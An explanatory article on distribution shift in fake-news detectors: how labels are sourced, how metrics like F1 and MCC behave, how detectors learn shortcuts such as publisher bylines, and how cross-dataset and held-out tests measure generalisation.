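# Distribution shift in news classifiers: satire, misleading headlines and incomplete articles

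## What is a news classifier, and what is distribution shift?

A news classifier is a program that takes the text of a news item and assigns it to a category. The category may be a topic, such as sport or business. In misinformation research, the program labels each article as reliable or false, and researchers call it a fake news detector, or simply a detector. Researchers build detectors because fact-checking by experts is slow and takes a lot of manual labour, as Murayama notes in *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021), a survey of 118 datasets.

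Developers train a news classifier on articles already labelled true or false, rather than writing rules to tell them apart. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings until its outputs match as many of the labels as possible. Developers then usually test the program on other articles from the same collection. In live news, topics change, new outlets appear, and some texts arrive in a form that no training article had. Distribution shift is this difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Data like the training set are called in-distribution, and other data are called out-of-distribution. Satire, misleading headlines and incomplete articles are three cases where distribution shift causes problems, for different reasons.

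### From article to label

In their textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe classification as assigning a category to an input. The detectors discussed here take only text as input. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) writes this as ŷ = f(t | θ), where t is the text, θ is the settings fixed by training, and ŷ is the predicted label, 0 for real and 1 for fake. The formula has no step for finding evidence outside the article, which is a serious limit because an invented report and an accurate one can share the same style and vocabulary.

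Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, built a detector simple enough to follow by hand. It first joins an article's headline and body, converts the text to lower case, and removes web addresses, digits and most punctuation. It then splits the text into tokens, the units that the model counts. Each token is a single word or a pair of neighbouring words. For example, an imaginary 400-word article headlined "Mayor resigns after audit finds missing funds" would yield tokens such as "audit" and "missing funds". The detector keeps at most 50,000 tokens, and only those that occur in at least five training articles and in no more than 90% of training articles.

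The program then gives each token a number that is high if the token is frequent in this article and rare elsewhere. Suppose "audit" occurs three times in the article and in 99 of 9,999 training articles. Its number is the product of 1 + ln 3 (about 2.1), which reflects its frequency in the article, and ln(10,000/100) + 1 (about 5.6), which reflects its rarity elsewhere. The result is about 11.8. After calculating a number for every token, the program scales the list of numbers, the vector x, to a length of one so that long articles do not outweigh short ones.

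The model is a logistic regression with one learned weight for each token. It multiplies each number in x by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant b to get a score z. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a probability that the article is false. If z is 1.2, the probability is 0.77. The classifier then compares this probability with a threshold, commonly 0.5, and labels the article "false". If a newsroom wanted to avoid accusing honest outlets, it could set the threshold at 0.9, and the classifier would label the same article reliable.

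More recent detectors replace the middle of this chain. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, tested twelve methods, from word-count models like Verma's to fine-tuned classifiers. Fine-tuned classifiers are language models that developers pretrain on general text and then train further on labelled news. They represent each token based on the words around it, but they still end in a probability and a threshold. Large language models can also work zero-shot, from an instruction without labelled examples, and they answer in words. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, still required a verdict from them and counted every reply other than "True" or "False" as an error.

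A detector of this kind has to return a label for any text it receives. The probability formula gives a number between 0 and 1 for a cake recipe or an article in Finnish, just as it does for a story about a mayor. Tokens outside the vocabulary contribute nothing to the score, so if the vocabulary contains none of an article's tokens, the score is b, a constant that does not depend on the article. Larger models have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large pretrained models, that unfamiliar inputs can produce wrong and overconfident predictions. Developers can add abstention, a rule for passing doubtful texts to a person, but the basic two-label design does not include it.

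### Where the labels come from

Who labelled a detector's training articles, and how, affects what it learns. Some labels apply to single claims. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, investigates individual statements and rates them on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". These verdicts rest on evidence, which makes them the most accurate labels available, but each one takes experts hours and covers only a sentence or two. Dell'Oglio and colleagues used LIAR-PLUS, a collection of about 12,800 such statements. Reducing the six grades to two is also awkward, because "barely true" counts as fake and "half true" as real.

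Researchers can apply these verdicts to whole articles by finding articles that repeat a checked claim. In the *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022), about 35,000 articles matched at least one claim, but for 54% of them the matched claims had no known verdict. Another 21% matched only true claims, 22% only false claims and 3% a mixture.

In a second method, someone reads each article and labels it as a whole. Two of the collections compared by Dell’Oglio and colleagues were labelled this way, and they contain only 326 and 486 articles. Kishi and colleagues report that the common article-labelled collections contain roughly 20,000 to 40,000 articles, and that the cost of annotation limits their range of topics and publishers. The larger figures deserve some suspicion. ISOT, one of the most popular collections, has 44,898 articles and usually counts as article-labelled, but Verma notes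 that all its real articles came from a single newswire and its fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Such labels reflect the publisher as much as the story, so a classifier trained on them can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no necessary link to truth.

Publisher-level labelling deliberately gives every article the rating of its outlet, as ISOT does by accident. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) gathers ratings from seven assessment sites and computes a summary label from one of them, Media Bias/Fact Check. An outlet counts as unreliable if the site flags it as a source of conspiracy or pseudoscience, or scores its factual reporting as low or very low. Outlets with high or very high scores count as reliable, and those in between as mixed. With 261 sources, this rule covers about 1.18 million articles, far more than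 people could label by hand.

Labelling articles by their publisher gets some of them wrong, because unreliable outlets print true stories and reliable ones make mistakes. The Monant data give a rough idea of how often. Among article-claim pairs from unreliable sources, 22% had a false verdict and 17% a true one. For reliable sources, the figures were 17% false and 20% true. Among pairs with a clear verdict, 56% were therefore false at the unreliable outlets and 46% at the reliable ones, a surprisingly small gap. The data probably exaggerate the problem for news in general, because fact-checkers seek out doubtful claims and software predicted many of the pairings. Still, a publisher's rating is a weak guide to whether any one of its medical articles is accurate.

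### Counting the errors

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its output with these labels. Suppose 1,000 articles go through a detector, and 100 of them are false.

| | Detector prints "false" | Detector prints "reliable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article is false | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Article is reliable | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 93.5%, but a program that labeled every article "reliable" would reach 90%. Precision, the share of flagged articles that are false, is 64% (80 of 125). Recall, the share of false articles that the detector flags, is 80% (80 of 100). The false-positive rate, the share of reliable articles that it wrongly flags, is 5% (45 of 900). This rate matters most to publishers, because each of those 45 flags is an unfounded accusation.

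F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. It is 0.71 for the false class and 0.96 for the reliable class. Macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is 0.84. It gives the small false class the same weight as the large reliable class, so a detector cannot score high by doing well only on reliable articles. Some researchers prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts at once.

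### How the data can change

All these scores describe the articles in the test. To say when they carry over to other articles, write x for a text, y for its correct label, and P(x, y) for the probability of drawing an article with that text and that label. Distribution shift means that P_train(x, y) differs from P_use(x, y). The joint probability splits in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out for software that tracks what students have learned:

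P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Each type of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), differs between training and use, while P(y | x), the correct label for any given text, stays the same. For example, a detector might be trained on election coverage and then applied to celebrity gossip. The standard of truth is the same for both, but the model has had little chance to learn weights for the vocabulary of gossip. Kishi and colleagues sorted four news collections by topic and found that three, including ISOT and NELA-GT-2019, consist largely of politics, while the fourth, FakeNewsNet, leans heavily towards entertainment. *Yesterday’s News* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for misinformation detectors, also lists time, event, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation as ways texts can change.

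Label shift is a change in the proportion of false news, P(y), while P(x | y), what false and reliable articles each look like, stays the same. The detector from the table has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On a collection in which half the articles are false, its precision is 94%. On a news feed in which one article in a hundred is false, it flags 80 of the 100 false articles among 10,000, along with 495 reliable ones, and its precision drops to 14%. The detector distinguishes the two kinds of article as well as before, but a much larger share of the articles are reliable, so more of the articles it flags are false positives.

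Such swings occur between research collections. After Kishi and colleagues dropped mixed and unrated outlets, fake articles made up 22% of NELA-GT-2019 and 52% of its successor a year later, no doubt partly because the later one covers twice as many sources. Verma measured how a changed proportion affects a score. A detector trained on some topics in ISOT and tested on others fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma kept every false article in the test set and sampled the reliable ones to match a fixed reference proportion, F1 rose to 0.94. Much of the drop therefore came from the changed proportion and a threshold that no longer suited it. The rest came from the detector getting worse at ranking false articles above reliable ones.

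Under concept shift, the correct label for the same text changes, so P(y | x) itself differs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, attributes this to a change in the definitions of the labels. A label can also become wrong over time. Yang and colleagues use the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, who left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami in 2023. A report that Messi plays in Paris was accurate in 2022, but the same report was false two years later. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest of the three types to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. Reweighting for new vocabulary or changing the threshold will not help if the old labels have become wrong.

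In practice, the types of shift usually occur together. A new outlet may bring new topics, a different share of false stories and a different labelling policy all at once. For this reason, Dell'Oglio and colleagues treat every dataset as a separate domain and say that their experiments cannot isolate the cause of a failure. The types can coincide even in theory. If every text has one fixed label, a feed with a larger share of false news also contains a different mix of texts, so label shift and covariate shift are both present.

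### Satire, misleading headlines and incomplete articles

Satire is invented or exaggerated news that its writers mean as amusement or criticism and do not expect readers to believe. The Onion, an American site, is the usual example. A satirical article is false if taken literally, so there is some reason for a detector to flag it, but whether it is *fake news* depends on the definition. Murayama contrasts broad definitions, which cover any fabricated story in the form of news, with narrow ones, which require an intention to mislead. Fact-checking sites, whose verdicts supply many of the labels for news classifiers, mostly ignore intention because it is so hard to establish.

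Dataset builders disagree about how to label satire. Two of the ten collections in the comparison by Dell'Oglio and colleagues place it in the real class, and others reserve that class for factual reporting. The same spoof could therefore be correctly labelled "real" in one collection and "fake" in another. This is the kind of concept shift that *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates with classes defined relative to a frame of reference. A detector can fit its training labels perfectly and still misclassify satire by its users' standards.

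A misleading headline gives an impression that its own article does not support, so the meaning of "false" is not in dispute. For example, "Vaccine linked to deaths" might appear above a report that investigators looked for a link and found none. Clickbait is closely related. Murayama describes it as a story with an eye-catching headline that aims to attract traffic, and counts the mismatch between headline and content as its main component. Misleading headlines are hard to detect because the headline may be only ten words long, above several hundred words of accurate reporting. The fault also lies in how the headline relates to the body, but Verma's pipeline joins the two before it counts anything, so the model's input does not show which words came from the headline. Labels add to the problem. A publisher-level label marks the article as reliable if the outlet is, and a single label for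 the whole article cannot separate a sound report from its bad headline.

An incomplete article is one that reaches the classifier with part of the published text missing. A paywall may cut it off after the first paragraph, or the software that collects web pages may save the wrong part of the page. *Exposing propaganda* (2024) reports that one article in a set for human annotation consisted mostly of video links, and only a notice about the publisher's cookie policy remained after collection. The annotators could not label it, and the researchers removed it. In *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite, the researchers inspected 200 collected texts by hand. Their rating scale included classes for pages unrelated to the intended source, tables that the software had mangled, and "about" pages to which a website had apparently redirected the collector.

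Missing text changes P(x) because fragments differ from whole articles. It also removes the evidence for the label, since a true story and a false one may have identical opening paragraphs. Human annotators can set such a text aside, but a detector without abstention still returns a verdict. Verma's pipeline makes the problem harder to notice because it scales the vector for a 40-word fragment to the same length as a full article's, so a user cannot tell from the final probability how little text it was based on. Standard data cleaning also keeps developers from seeing the worst cases. Kishi and colleagues removed articles without body text before training, and Verma dropped texts shorter than 20 characters. Both steps are sensible, but the resulting test scores do not measure how a detector handles the empty and near-empty pages that a live system will receive.

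## Why can a detector score almost perfectly in testing and fail on other news?

A detector's published score usually comes from testing it on articles from the same collection as its training data. To measure performance on other collections, Kishi and colleagues trained separate copies of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on ISOT, FakeNewsNet, NELA-GT-2019 and Kaggle, a collection from a competition on the website of that name. They then compared the four detectors on test articles from each collection except NELA-GT-2019, which they left out of this comparison because it has only publisher-level labels. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with bold figures where the training and test articles come from the same collection.

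| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | **0.631** | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | **0.768** | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | **0.999** |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The ISOT detector makes almost no mistakes on ISOT but does very badly on the other two collections. ISOT is also unusually easy for detectors trained elsewhere. The Kaggle detector scored higher on ISOT than on Kaggle's own test articles, and the NELA detector reached 0.961 on ISOT even though its training labels described outlets rather than articles. Both patterns probably arise because all of ISOT's reliable articles come from Reuters. A detector that has learned how mainstream news usually reads can separate ISOT's two classes, while a detector trained on ISOT doesn't need to learn anything that applies beyond Reuters.

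### What a score of 0.224 means

Of the 18,018 articles in FakeNewsNet, 4,444 (24.7%) are false. A program that labeled every article false would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.247 for the false class, giving an F1 of 0.40. Its F1 for the reliable class would be 0, so its macro-F1 would be 0.20. A program that labeled every article reliable would have a macro-F1 of 0.43. The ISOT detector's 0.224 is about half of that and close to the score for labeling everything false.

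A low macro-F1 does not show whether a detector mostly flags reliable articles or misses false ones, so the accuracy figure matters too. The ISOT detector labelled 28.5% of the FakeNewsNet test articles correctly. It therefore wrongly flagged between 62% of the reliable articles, if all its correct labels were on reliable articles, and about 95%, if it caught every false article.

The exact share of reliable articles that the detector flagged is harder to pin down. If 24.7% of the test articles were false, a detector that flagged most reliable articles and hardly any false ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.222, and one that flagged nearly everything would have 0.253. The reported 0.224 is closer to the first, but such a detector is hard to believe. A simpler explanation is that the test set contained slightly more false articles, about 28%. A detector that flagged nearly everything would then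 have the reported accuracy of 0.285 and macro-F1 of 0.224. The same share also reproduces the scores of a second ISOT detector in the paper, which was trained with extra unlabelled articles (0.290 and 0.232). This is an inference, and it appears to conflict with Kishi and colleagues' statement that their split preserved the proportion of labels.

Hoy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, trained many kinds of model on the ISOT collection and tested them on others. On a smaller FakeNewsNet set, the models on average recognised 23% of the reliable articles and 83% of the false ones. On a collection called Kaggle Fake or Real, the figures were 37% and 81%. On average, the models labelled most articles in both collections as false, including most of the reliable ones.

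The Kaggle result of Kishi and colleagues does not clearly fit the idea that an ISOT detector labels anything unlike Reuters as false. The ISOT detector had an accuracy of 0.548 and a macro-F1 of 0.354 on Kaggle, about what a program would score by giving nearly every article the same label. According to *Dac-Fake* (2025), a paper on another detector, Kaggle's training set has 10,387 real and 10,413 false articles. Subtracting these from the totals that Kishi and colleagues give leaves a test set of 2,880 real and 2,313 false articles. Labelling all of them reliable would give an accuracy of 0.555 and a macro-F1 of 0.357, while labelling all of them false would give 0.445 and 0.308. On these counts, the detector labelled nearly everything reliable on Kaggle and nearly everything false on FakeNewsNet. If the two label codes are swapped in either paper, it labelled nearly everything false on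 Kaggle too. Kishi and colleagues do not provide a table of correct and incorrect labels for each class, which would settle which label it gave.

### Learning the publisher

Verma treats each article as a pair, d = (s, c). The content c is the part that bears on whether the article is true, and the provenance signature s consists of the publisher's formatting, vocabulary and editing habits. The mutual information I(s; y) measures how much knowing s reduces uncertainty about the label y. It is very high in ISOT, because the two classes have no publishers in common, and much lower in live news. Training rewards only correct labels, so a detector will rely on s if s is easier to extract than c. A bigger model or more articles from the same outlets will not change this.

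The most obvious part of the signature is in the text. Reuters stories typically open with a city name followed by the agency's name in brackets. Verma found the name in 99.2% of ISOT's real articles and 0.04% of its false ones. A program with the single rule "reliable if the text contains 'Reuters', otherwise false" would be right about 99.6% of the time on ISOT without checking whether any article is true. On a collection where few articles mention the agency, it would label almost every article false.

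Detectors do learn this rule. Hoy trained a logistic regression on ISOT and applied LIME, which estimates which words pushed a model towards a decision, to 100 unseen articles. "Reuters" topped the list of words that favoured "real", with 52 appearances, followed by "Washington" with 19 and "Wednesday" with 13. The words that favoured "fake" included "Trump", "just" and "image". Kishi and colleagues mention removing line breaks and stray symbols from their articles but not the agency's name, so the name was probably still in their detector's input.

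Deleting the name helps little. Verma removed it from every article, dropped the field that names each article's subject, and deleted 6,251 duplicate documents, but F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 was still 0.926 after the 1,000 words with the largest weights were deleted, and a detector trained on only 543 articles reached 0.933. The signature is spread across the whole writing style, so deleting a short list of words won't remove it. A test on LIAR, a collection of short statements rated by PolitiFact, suggests that Verma's models had learned little else. All three had an ROC-AUC between 0.54 and 0.57. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a random false item a higher score than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5. None of the models did better than always choosing the more common label, though LIAR's items are much shorter than ISOT's articles, which may account for part of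 the failure.

*SoK* (2023), a critical review of misinformation detection, tested a detector whose true training articles all came from Reuters. It was 72.7% accurate on 100 genuine Reuters stories and 67.3% accurate on 100 genuine New York Times stories, which is not a statistically significant difference. On modified versions of the two sets, which mixed true and untrue stories, it labelled every true Reuters story false but accepted 73.5% of the untrue New York Times stories. A detector that had simply learned to label Reuters stories true would have done the opposite. Perhaps the modification removed some other feature it relied on. A detector trained on a collection with only one reliable publisher will probably learn a shortcut, but the collection doesn't determine which one.

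### Topic, sentiment, style and date

Topic, like publisher, can serve as a proxy for truth. The ISOT dataset files reliable articles under the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and false ones under six others. A classifier given only this subject field reaches an F1 of 1.000. Developers can drop the field, but the articles' vocabulary will still reflect the difference in topics.

Sentiment can also separate true items from false ones. In AntiVax, a set of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, *Truth over Tricks* classifies 239 of 500 false items as negative in tone, against only 56 of 500 true ones. A detector trained on AntiVax could do fairly well by flagging negative tweets, but it would then wrongly flag a patient's accurate but unhappy post about side effects.

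Style is less consistent. In one collection from the Kaggle site, the same paper counts 442 of 500 false items and 210 of 500 real ones as subjective rather than neutral. In another, the figures are 194 and 459. A detector trained on the first collection would learn to treat subjective writing as a sign of false news, and one trained on the second would learn the reverse. The difference may come from the outlets involved or from inconsistent labelling, and a detector cannot distinguish between these causes.

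A detector can use dates to separate real from false articles when one class comes from a narrower period than the other. Hoy's analysis of Kaggle Fake or Real lists "2016" and "October" among the strongest signs of a false article, alongside "Hillary" and "election". The model has learned to associate coverage of the last weeks of a US election campaign with false articles. In ISOT, 2,926 false articles have dates outside the period that the real ones cover. Verma nevertheless found that detectors trained on one period of ISOT performed almost as well on another, probably because Reuters kept the same house style throughout. That result does not carry over to collections with a more varied mix of outlets. The NELA detector of Kishi and colleagues scored 0.787 on articles from its own year but 0.613 on the following year's, with the same labelling rule. The number of outlets almost doubled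 in between, so the change of year is not the only possible cause.

All of these shortcuts raise a detector's score on a random train-test split. A developer shuffles the collection and sets aside, say, a fifth of it for testing. Shuffling spreads publishers, topics, tones and dates evenly over the two parts, so a feature that predicts the label in one part also predicts it in the other. Shuffling can also put copies of the same article in both parts. In an ISOT split without duplicate removal, Verma found that 19.4% of the test documents also appeared word for word in the training set.

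### Tests that reverse a shortcut

*Truth over Tricks* reports a more controlled test on 16 collections of news, rumours and factual claims, each with at most 1,000 items and nearly all split equally between true and false. The researchers used existing classifiers to tag every item for sentiment, style and topic. They also measured its perplexity, which is how improbable its wording is according to GPT-2, an early language model. For each feature, they built training sets in which the feature and the label always went together, and test sets with the pairing reversed. For sentiment, every training item was either true and negative or false and positive, and every test item was either true and positive or false and negative. A detector that relied on sentiment would get nearly everything wrong in the test, while one that judged truth would be unaffected by the switch.

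As a control, the researchers trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size and tested it on the same items. They did not alter the texts, so any shortcut was already in the collections. The table shows results for DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a small classifier trained on top.

| Collection (average words per item) | Feature reversed | Test items | Accuracy, random training | Accuracy, reversed feature |
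|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme (14) | Sentiment | 29 | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| GossipCop (767) | Perplexity | 43 | 79.1% | 25.6% |
| Tianchi (543) | Topic | 57 | 80.7% | 35.1% |
| Kaggle1 (410) | Style | 63 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Kaggle2 (438) | Topic | 77 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Tianchi (543) | Style | 14 | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| MultiLingual (33) | Style | 27 | 63.0% | 92.6% |

Testing 16 collections on four features gives 64 comparisons, one of which has no defined change. Accuracy fell in 47 of the other 63, stayed the same in nine and rose in seven. Some of the falls were very large. CATCH, a method designed to resist misleading correlations, dropped from 76.6% to 29.7% on Pheme when the topics were reversed.

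Chance is a more likely explanation for the rises in accuracy than the one *Truth over Tricks* suggests, which is that a shortcut sometimes happens to agree with the truth. The test reverses the pairing between shortcut and label, so a detector that followed the shortcut should do worse. The gain on Tianchi was three more correct answers out of 14. On COCO, a set of short COVID-19 texts, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on a test set of two items.

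The small test sets, which range from two to 92 items, also weaken the evidence for the falls, and the researchers reported the best of five runs for each experiment. Accuracy fell much more on short items. It dropped by about 25 percentage points on average across the nine collections whose items average under 50 words, and by about 7 across the seven with longer items, which are closer to ordinary news articles. A tweet offers few clues besides its tone and topic, while a full article also contains traces of its publisher's habits, which remain when a researcher reverses the sentiment. An unchanged score, such as the 98.7% on Kaggle2, is therefore weak evidence that a detector has avoided shortcuts, because it may be using one other than sentiment.

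In a separate set of tests, the researchers had a language model rewrite the items so that each label went with a particular tone, sentiment or vocabulary. The trained detectors mostly failed when the pairing changed.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In these artificial training sets, the rule "positive items are false" gives the same answers as a rule about truth. This is an extreme case of underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data and the usual test equally well, so the test score cannot show which one a detector has learned.

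Suppose a detector uses two features of an article: r is 1 if the text names Reuters, and w is 1 if it dates events by the day of the week. Suppose also that every reliable article in the training set has both features and every false article has neither. The detector computes z = 4 − a·r − b·w and converts it into a probability that the article is false. Whenever a + b = 8, reliable articles get z = −4, a probability of 2%, and false ones get z = 4, or 98%. All such detectors score 100% on a random test split.

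The three detectors disagree about an honest newspaper article that mentions "Wednesday" but not Reuters. The detector with a = 8 and b = 0 gives a 98% probability that the article is false, the one with a = 0 and b = 8 gives 2%, and the one with a = b = 4 gives 50%. The original test did not reveal this disagreement.

Verma's logistic regression always picks the even split in such ties, because its training formula penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 32 for a = b = 4 and 64 for the other two choices. Neural network training generally doesn't guarantee the same choice every time. It starts from random settings and processes the articles in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore produce different rules with the same test score.

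Misinformation research has examined whether networks trained with different seeds get similar test scores, but not whether they behave alike on other texts. Sikosana (2026), in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, trained five kinds of neural network on COVID-19 texts, three times each with different seeds. On one collection, average macro-F1 ranged only from 0.9945 to 0.9957 across the five kinds, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.0043, so the seed hardly affected the usual score. Sikosana did not test the trained networks on a collection they had not seen, so the experiment cannot show whether networks with near-identical scores would behave differently there. *Truth over Tricks* ran each experiment five times, which could have shown how much results vary between runs, but reported only the best run.

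Verma comes closest to demonstrating this on news, using two types of model instead of two seeds. Logistic regression and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, both scored above 0.99 on a random split of ISOT. Verma then trained them on some topics and tested them on others. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks false articles above reliable ones across all thresholds, fell by 5.2 points for logistic regression and 12.9 points for DistilBERT. With the proportion of false articles corrected as before, F1 was 0.94 for logistic regression and 0.689 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT had scored 0.9995 on validation articles from its training topics, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the model that did worse on new topics.

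Developers have to look for two kinds of failure in different ways. Some drops in performance are predictable. A developer who knows that all the reliable training articles came from one agency can expect the detector to have trouble with other honest outlets, and can confirm this by testing it on one of them. With underspecification, the size and even the direction of the error depend on accidents of training. A good result on unfamiliar news then applies only to the trained copy that was tested, since retraining on the same articles with a new seed could change the result. Developers can check for this by training several copies and comparing their answers on the same unfamiliar articles.

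### Is style a legitimate clue?

One could reasonably object that style does carry information about reliability, because professional newsrooms employ editors and sites that invent stories often do not. Readers use such signs, so it would be strange to forbid a detector from using them.

Hoy described articles with 34 features, such as sentence length, pronouns and punctuation, instead of the words themselves. One model using only these features reached 96% accuracy on ISOT. On collections the models had not seen, style-based models averaged only 52% accuracy, compared with 47% to 49% for word-based ones. The accuracy of the style-based models also varied less, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points against 13 to 18. These averages probably understate how well all the features transfer. When models were trained on one of two particular collections and tested on the other, accuracy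 was around 30% in both directions, which suggests that one of the two has its labels reversed.

The NELA detector is better evidence that writing style can help identify unreliable news. It was trained on a wide range of outlets and scored between 0.600 and 0.961 on three collections it had never seen. Even the lowest score beats the 0.43 that a program would get on FakeNewsNet by labeling every article reliable. Some features of how unreliable outlets write evidently hold across collections.

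The NELA detector, though, has mostly learned to recognise a type of outlet. How much that helps with individual articles depends on how often unreliable outlets publish falsehoods. In the Monant medical collection, where the gap in falsehoods between reliable and unreliable outlets was small, a detector that judged every article by its type of outlet would be right about 55% of the time on claims with a clear verdict, even if it identified the type perfectly. The figure for ordinary news is probably higher. Such a detector could help an editor decide what to check first, but its output is poor grounds for labelling a particular story false. It also works against honest newcomers and small local sites that lack a professional house style.

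*Truth over Tricks* also tests detectors on sentences whose style gives no clue to whether they are true. The researchers turned questions with known answers into plain sentences, then made false versions by swapping in wrong answers. One true sentence gives December 1972 as the last time anyone was on the moon, and a false version would differ only in the date. Detectors that did well on the vaccine tweets were only slightly better than guessing on these sentences.

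## How is performance on unfamiliar news measured?

Researchers measure how a detector handles unfamiliar news by keeping part of the news out of the training set and testing the detector on it. The result depends on what they keep out. The table lists the usual tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What developers keep out of training | What training and test articles still have in common |
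|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual articles, picked at random | Publishers, topics, period and labelling rule |
| Held-out period | Every article from certain dates | Most publishers and the labelling rule |
| Held-out publisher | Every article from certain outlets | Topics, period and labelling rule |
| Cross-dataset | Everything except one collection | Only what the two collections happen to share |
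| Leave-one-dataset-out | One whole collection | Only what that collection shares with the others |

A random split measures how well a detector has learned the collection it was trained on. The score cannot show whether the detector relies on a shortcut, but it is a useful baseline for the other tests.

Testing a detector on articles from a period excluded from its training data measures how well it handles new names and events. But if the same outlets publish in both periods, a detector that only recognises outlets will still do well. When Verma split the ISOT dataset by date, average precision fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964, so Verma recommends splitting it by topic or source instead.

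Holding out publishers tests a detector on outlets that were absent from training, so it cannot rely on bylines or formatting it has already seen. Some collections do not allow this test. Removing Reuters from ISOT, for example, would leave no reliable articles to train on. The held-out outlets may also closely resemble those in training, which makes the test easier. A detector trained on twenty tabloids has an advantage when tested on another tabloid. If articles are labelled by publisher, a good score shows only that the detector can recognise new outlets of a familiar type.

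A cross-dataset test trains a detector on one collection of articles and tests it on another, as Kishi and colleagues did with ISOT and FakeNewsNet. This resembles an organisation running a ready-made detector on its own articles. The test can show that a detector fails, but usually not why, because the two collections differ in many ways.

A leave-one-dataset-out test pools all collections but one for training, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each collection has been the test set. This comes closest to good practice, because a sensible developer would train on all the labelled news available. Scores are often higher than in cross-dataset tests because the training set is more varied, but one large collection can dominate the pool.

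### Choosing a score

F1 changes with the share of false articles in a test set, and it can be high even for a detector that has learned nothing. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to separate propaganda from mainstream reporting on the war in Ukraine. One version that used only the articles' text had an F1 of 88.5 out of 100 on a random split and 0 on outlets it had not seen, which looks like a complete failure on new sources.

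The detector's accuracy was 79.45% on the random split and 20.54% on the new outlets, which add up to almost exactly 100%. If propaganda made up 79.45% of both test sets, a program that labelled every article propaganda would have an F1 of 88.5, and one that labelled every article mainstream would have an F1 of 0. The detector therefore almost certainly gave every article in a test set the same label. The two F1 scores differ only because that label was propaganda on the random split and mainstream on the new outlets.

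The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by using all four counts of correct and incorrect labels. Let TP be the false articles that the detector flags, FN the false articles it misses, FP the reliable articles it flags and TN the reliable articles it passes. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The score is 1 if every label is correct, about 0 if the program guesses and −1 if every label is wrong. If a program gives every article the same label, the denominator is zero, and researchers set the MCC to 0 by convention. Both of Faye's text-only results would therefore score 0. The example detector from the first section, which flagged 80 of 100 false articles and 45 of 900 reliable ones, has an MCC of (80 × 855 − 45 × 20) / 99,216, or 0.68.

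MCC still depends on the share of false articles, though less than F1 does. Here is the same detector, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, on three kinds of feed:

| Share of false articles | F1 for the false class | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Both scores also depend on the threshold. The F1 of Verma's word-count detector fell to 0.81 on unseen ISOT topics, but would have been 0.89 at the best possible threshold. Finding that threshold requires labelled articles from the new topics, which a live system does not have.

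*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) recommends reporting the generalisation gap as standard, and defines it as a detector's F1 on its own dataset minus its F1 on another dataset without further training. Researchers can also calculate the gap with MCC. The ISOT detector of Kishi and colleagues has a gap of 0.999 − 0.224 = 0.775 on FakeNewsNet. Their Kaggle detector has a negative gap on ISOT, 0.631 − 0.816 = −0.185. A gap of zero can also mean that a detector guesses on both familiar and unfamiliar news, so the gap is only informative alongside the two scores.

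The same paper uses Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, to show how a performance gap could arise. The genuine articles in the collection are short wire reports, and the fabricated ones are long opinion pieces. A detector reached an F1 of 0.929 on it, but a detector that relied on length would fail on any collection where false articles are not longer.

Average accuracy can hide a failure on one kind of news. A worst-genre score reveals it by reporting the lowest score a detector gets on any genre in the test set. In misinfo-general, a large benchmark described below, satire makes up only 0.42% of the articles from 2022, so a detector that got all of them wrong would lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy. *Yesterday's News*, which introduces the benchmark, estimates a typical accuracy of 93% on reliable outlets of the political centre, 31% on unreliable right-leaning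 outlets and 7% on left-leaning satire.

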